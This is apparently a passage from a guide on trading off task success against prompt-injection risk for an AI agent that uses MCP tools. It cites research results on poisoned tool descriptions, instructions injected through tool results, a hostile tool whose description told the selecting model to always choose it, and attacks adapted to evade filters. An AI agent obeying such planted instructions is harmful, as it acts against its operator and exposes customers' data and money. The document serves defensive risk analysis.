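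Other scores have similar problems. *MCPXKIT* (2025) rates attacks by combining their success rate, severity, lasting scope and difficulty. An attack at the highest severity level, 7, scores 6.47, while one at level 3 scores 8.38 because it is easier and succeeded in all ten trials. A company that dealt with attacks in order of score would address the less severe one first.

A weighted sum at least shows how much each factor counts against the others. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) starts with task success and subtracts 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens and 0.002 for every second. By this measure, Gemma 4, one of the models tested, scored 0.118 higher when it wrote scripts to call its tools than when it called them one at a time. With time weighted ten times as heavily, the scripts scored 0.099 lower. Rai published the results under five sets of weights, so readers can check whether a conclusion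 holds under their own priorities, but the score does not include attacks.

### Dropping options that are worse on both counts

The retailer can rule out some options without an exchange rate. It can plot each option's task success against its attack success, then drop any option if another has at least as much task success and no more attack success, and is better on at least one of the two. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier.

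*AttriGuard* (2026) provides an example with GPT-4.1 mini. Its defence checks whether the model would still make a tool call after the defence has weakened any instructions in the tool results. The table shows three versions:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weakening, used only for the check | 0.00% | 67.65% | 67.39% |
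| Stricter comparison of tool calls | 0.00% | 64.71% | 63.04% |
| Agent itself sees only the weakened results | 0.00% | 61.76% | 54.35% |

The first version is the best of the three, since the others complete fewer tasks and stop no more attacks. However, the completion rates without an attack are consistent with 23, 22 and 21 out of 34 tasks, and the retailer should not drop an option because of a one-task gap.

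Hasan and colleagues drew similar plots for agents given fuller tool descriptions, with execution steps on the horizontal axis. GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen3-Next were often on the frontier, while two larger open models usually took more steps for similar accuracy. The researchers did not measure attacks, so the plots can't show whether the fuller descriptions were safe.

Plotting usefulness against exposure can rule out some options, but it rarely leaves only one. The full and short descriptions would probably both stay on the frontier, because agents complete more tasks with the full ones, and the short ones may let through fewer attacks.

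### Counting the tools an agent can reach

Testing attacks is expensive, so a retailer might count dangerous tools instead. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) count the visible tools at each step that can change or send something. They also calculate a weighted count, in which a tool with irreversible effects, such as transferring money, counts four times as much as one whose effects are easy to undo.

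The test agent was a simple program that obeyed any injected instruction if it could see the tool needed to carry it out. When it could see all 100 tools, 26 of which were risky, every attack succeeded. Showing only the ten tools that best matched the request reduced the average number of risky tools to 2.66 and the weighted count from 95 to 7.77. But every attack still succeeded, because the tool the attacker wanted remained in view.

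Hao and Tan calculate a server's "residual risk" by multiplying its exposure by the share that controls don't cover, with weights set by hand. In their document workflow, new controls reduced this number from 15.75 to 5.40, but attacks there did not become less successful.

Counts are still useful for finding changes. If a server update doubles the number of tools that can send data out, the retailer should find out why before running any tests. It should not use the count as a substitute for the attack success rate.

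### Whether anyone has measured both effects of one change

No published study seems to have varied how much detail tool descriptions contain and measured both task success and attack success, so the retailer has to combine results from different experiments or run its own.

Rai's work comes closest, but it varied how many tools the agent saw and how it called them. It used a simulated company with 42 tools and three open models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B:

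| Set-up | Tasks completed (119 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded (108 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| All tool definitions, ordinary calls | 85.7% | 14.8% |
| Small selection of tools, ordinary calls | 82.4% | Not tested |
| Search for tools, calls through scripts | 99.2% | 9.3% |
| Small selection of tools, calls through scripts | 98.3% | 0% |

Both results are better in the bottom row than in the top one, but the two improvements seem to have different causes. The gain in task success seems to come from the scripts, since a small selection with ordinary calls did slightly worse than the full list. Rai attributes the fall in attacks mainly to the small selection, which usually left out the tool the attacker needed. The attack runs were a separate, exploratory test with only six tasks.

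The small selection depends on a trustworthy process for choosing it. When Rai added a hostile tool whose description included an instruction to always choose it, a general-purpose model doing the selecting chose it in all 39 tasks.

Two other papers offer weaker evidence. In *VeriGrey* (2026), limiting the tools available to the coding agent Gemini CLI stopped many attacks, and the agent still always produced a code change, though this does not show whether the changes were as good as before. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) projects that loading fewer tool definitions would cut the success rate of attacks that use poisoned definitions from 38% to 6%, but it does not test this on a running agent.

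### An expected-value rule

The retailer can put both effects into money. It should admit a field if the value of the extra completed tasks, minus the extra running cost, exceeds the expected loss from extra compromises:

(extra successes × value of each) − running cost > extra compromises × loss from each

Here a compromise means an attack that reaches its goal. The comparison between full and short descriptions needs seven inputs, and only two of them come from measurements:

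| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extra task success with full descriptions | 5.85 points | Measured by Hasan and colleagues |
| Extra steps with full descriptions | 67.46% | Measured by Hasan and colleagues, mostly against another team's runs |
| Value of a completed task | $4 | Invented |
| Running cost of a task with short descriptions | $0.10 | Invented |
| Share of tasks that meet an attack | 1 in 10,000 | Invented |
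| Attack success with short descriptions | 30% | Invented |
| Attack success with full descriptions | 45% | Invented |

Over 1,000 tasks, the full descriptions add 58.5 successes, worth $234. If the running cost is proportional to the number of steps, it rises by $67.46, leaving a gain of $166.54 before any losses from attacks.

The 1,000 tasks would encounter about 0.1 attacks on average, so raising attack success by 15 percentage points adds about 0.015 compromises. The $166.54 gain outweighs the added loss if a compromise costs less than about $11,100 ($166.54 / 0.015).

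If the worst an attacker can do is misdirect an $80 parcel, the expected extra loss is $1.20, and the full descriptions are clearly worthwhile. If a compromise could expose the customer database, the loss might be far above $11,100. The retailer can reduce the possible loss by narrowing the assistant's permissions, which may help more than shortening a description.

The attack rate is the hardest input to estimate, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

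| Tasks that meet an attack | Extra compromises per 1,000 tasks | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0015 | About $111,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015 | About $11,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | About $1,110 |

The retailer can search old tickets to help estimate the rate of attempted attacks. If it finds none in 30,000 tickets, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, at least for the kinds of attack its staff would recognise. The search gives no information about attacks through the firm's server.

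MCP Security Bench's score can give the opposite answer. Suppose that the assistant, under attack, completes 70% of tasks with short descriptions and 75.85% with full ones. The scores would be 49% for the short descriptions and about 42% for the full ones, so the short ones would score higher no matter how much a compromise cost. The score treats every task as attacked, while the retailer expects an attack on one task in 10,000.

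### The same sum for each model

The two measured inputs are medians across four models, and no single model produced both. The next table repeats the calculation with each model's own results and the same invented inputs:

| Model | Extra task success | Change in steps | Gain per 1,000 tasks | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.26 points | +54% | $396 | About $26,400 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.63 points | −26% | $252 | About $16,800 |
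| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.06 points | +81% | $162 | About $10,800 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.57 points | +102% | −$79 | None |

With GLM-4.5, the full descriptions lose money even if nobody attacks. With GPT-4.1, they can still pay off when the loss is more than twice the median-based estimate. The retailer should therefore use the results for the model it uses and treat the $11,100 figure as an illustration of the method.

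### A third option: full descriptions written in-house

The retailer could also write its own full descriptions and have its client show the model those instead of the firm's. An attacker who took over the firm's server could then no longer put instructions in the descriptions, but could still put them in tool results and error messages.

Suppose the in-house version keeps the whole gain in task success, leaves attack success at 30%, and costs $50 in staff time per 1,000 tasks (all invented). It then gains $116.54 over short descriptions with no extra compromises, so on these figures the short descriptions are never the best choice. The firm's own full descriptions gain $50 more but add 0.015 compromises, so the in-house version is better whenever a compromise costs more than about $3,300.

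If the in-house descriptions let attack success rise to 35%, they would beat the firm's version above $5,000 and lose to the short version above about $23,300. Each point of task success is worth $40 per 1,000 tasks, so a rewrite that lowered task success by three points would lose its advantage over the short version.

Software can do some of this work. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions from the code of 52 tools on 12 servers and removed statements that failed when they ran the tools. Across 208 tasks, task success rose by 4.3% on average compared with the original descriptions. Each description cost $0.013 to generate, and running costs rose by 4%.

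The method needs the tool's code, so the retailer could use it for the ticket and customer servers but not for the firm's remote one. It doesn't fully protect against a hostile developer either. In tests, attacks that used misleading names in the code, refined over 15 rounds, succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. For a server the retailer doesn't control, a person still has to write the description from the firm's documentation and test calls.

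### How many trials the retailer needs

The invented 30% and 45% should give way to the retailer's own measurements. The number of attack runs it needs for each version is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two attack success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 30% and 45%, *n* is about 163 runs per version, or 326 in all.

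Published tests are often much smaller. *MCPSecBench* (2025), for example, ran each attack 15 times. With 15 runs per version, the retailer would miss a rise from 30% to 45% in more than four out of five tests.

Detecting a change in a low rate takes many more runs. The retailer would need about 5,850 runs per version to detect a rise from 0.4%, the lowest rate that Shaikh and Montaruli measured, to 0.8%. A company with a very resistant model may therefore never find out whether a longer description doubles its risk.

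If no attack succeeds in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, so the retailer can use 3% in its calculation instead of zero. If the rate were near zero with the short descriptions and might reach 3% with the full ones, the full ones would add at most 0.003 compromises per 1,000 tasks, and the break-even loss would be about $55,500.

These numbers are reliable only if each run is an independent test. Rai's 119 tasks came from 21 templates. When Rai allowed for this, two of the six statistically significant results in the main analysis were no longer significant. Similarly, 163 runs of five attacks with slightly different wording provide much less information than 163 different attacks. The test of usefulness also needs enough runs. Rai estimated that detecting a two-point difference in task success would take about 300 pairs of runs.

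### Where the sum can mislead

Attackers adapt, so a rate of successful attacks measured with published attacks is probably too low. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, the filter let through 0.0% of standard attacks on the AgentDojo tests and 8.0% of attacks the researchers had adapted to it.

Attackers can also make more attempts, because they return to whatever works. If the full descriptions raised attack success from 30% to 45% and attracted 50% more attempts, the extra compromises would rise from 0.015 to 0.0375 per 1,000 tasks. The break-even loss would fall from $11,100 to about $4,400.

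An average also doesn't show when the losses occur. For a retailer with 1,000 tasks a day, one attack in 10,000 tasks could mean one hostile ticket every ten days, or one day in 27 years when a poisoned definition reaches every task. On that day, the full descriptions would lead to about 450 compromises and the short ones to about 300. The average is the same in both cases, but only the poisoned definition could overwhelm the staff who repair the damage.

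The problem is worse when a single loss could close the business. Suppose one compromise would cost $10 million and one task in 10 million is attacked. The expected extra loss is $150 per 1,000 tasks, so the full descriptions narrowly pass the rule. At a million tasks a year, the retailer would accept an extra 1.5% annual chance of ruin for an expected profit of about $16,500.

Risks also combine across servers, as in Willison's lethal trifecta. A tool that reads customer records, a tool that reads tickets and a free-text argument on the delivery firm's tool might each pass the calculation when assessed separately. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk labels also miss such combinations. The retailer should calculate the loss for a whole attack path in its threat model, and repeat the calculation for every field that would complete that path.

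### When a fixed limit should replace the sum

A fixed limit is a rule that no amount of benefit can override, such as "the assistant never redirects a parcel without a person's approval". It suits losses that the retailer could not survive or reverse, and harm to people who have no say in the decision. If the customer database leaked, much of the harm would fall on customers, so a calculation based only on the retailer's own losses would understate it. Disclosures that the law forbids are also ruled out, whatever their benefit.

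Fixed limits also help when the retailer can't estimate an input well enough. In the earlier example, changing the attack rate tenfold in either direction put the break-even loss anywhere from $1,110 to $111,000. If the retailer thinks a compromise would cost about $20,000 but has no idea which attack rate is right, it can't use the calculation to decide. A simple limit that removes the dangerous action may be better than a more detailed estimate.

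Iyer and Babu combine the two approaches. Their system hides a risky tool until a trusted step has established a particular fact, such as the recipient of an email. If none can, the tool stays hidden and the agent asks for human help. Within that limit, an adjustable penalty makes the system prefer safer ways of doing a task.

With the limit in place, no injected call succeeded at any setting of the penalty. The penalty affected only usefulness, and task completion rose from 89% at a low setting to 100% at the default. In tests with seven commercial and open models, attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the system showed each tool as soon as the task needed it, and never when it also required the trusted fact. The average task used about 17% more tokens.

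The protection depends on who can establish the fact. If text from an email could mark a recipient as confirmed, an attacker could write that text, and Iyer and Babu report that the defence then fails. The defence also does not prevent false arguments once a tool is available, so an approved redirection could still go to the wrong address.

The retailer could set fixed limits on redirections, refunds, passwords and bulk access to customer records. It could then use the calculation for choices inside those limits, such as whether `track_parcel` needs examples in its description or whether the firm needs a postcode.

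### When to repeat the exercise

The retailer should record the date and every input, so that it knows which numbers a later change affects.

| Change | What to measure or estimate again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new reasoning setting | Task success, running cost and attack success for every option |
| New server or tool | Attack success across all servers, and the loss along any new attack path |
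| Changed tool definition | Task success and attack success for that server's tools |
| New permission scope | The loss from a compromise |
| Protocol revision | The inventory of fields, then any decision about a field that changed |

A new model is the strongest reason to weigh a field's benefit and risk again. Full descriptions made money for GPT-4.1 and lost money for GLM-4.5, and attack success varies at least as much between models. A change of settings can also matter, as turning on reasoning did in the MCPTox tests by Wang and colleagues.

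With a hash, the retailer can tell only that a definition has changed. Hao and Tan propose keeping a structured record of each server's descriptions, schemas, high-risk arguments and controls, and comparing it at every update. The retailer would then see a reason to repeat the leak test if an update added a free-text argument, but might need only a quick look if it corrected a spelling.

A protocol revision can change who receives a field without any action by the retailer. The July 2026 revision did this by moving the client's name into every request. The next date to watch is 28 July 2027, when the maintainers may start to remove the deprecated features.

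Even if the retailer changes nothing for six months, it should repeat the attack tests with newly published techniques. The task success rate will probably be about the same, but the attack success rate may have risen because attackers have learned something new.
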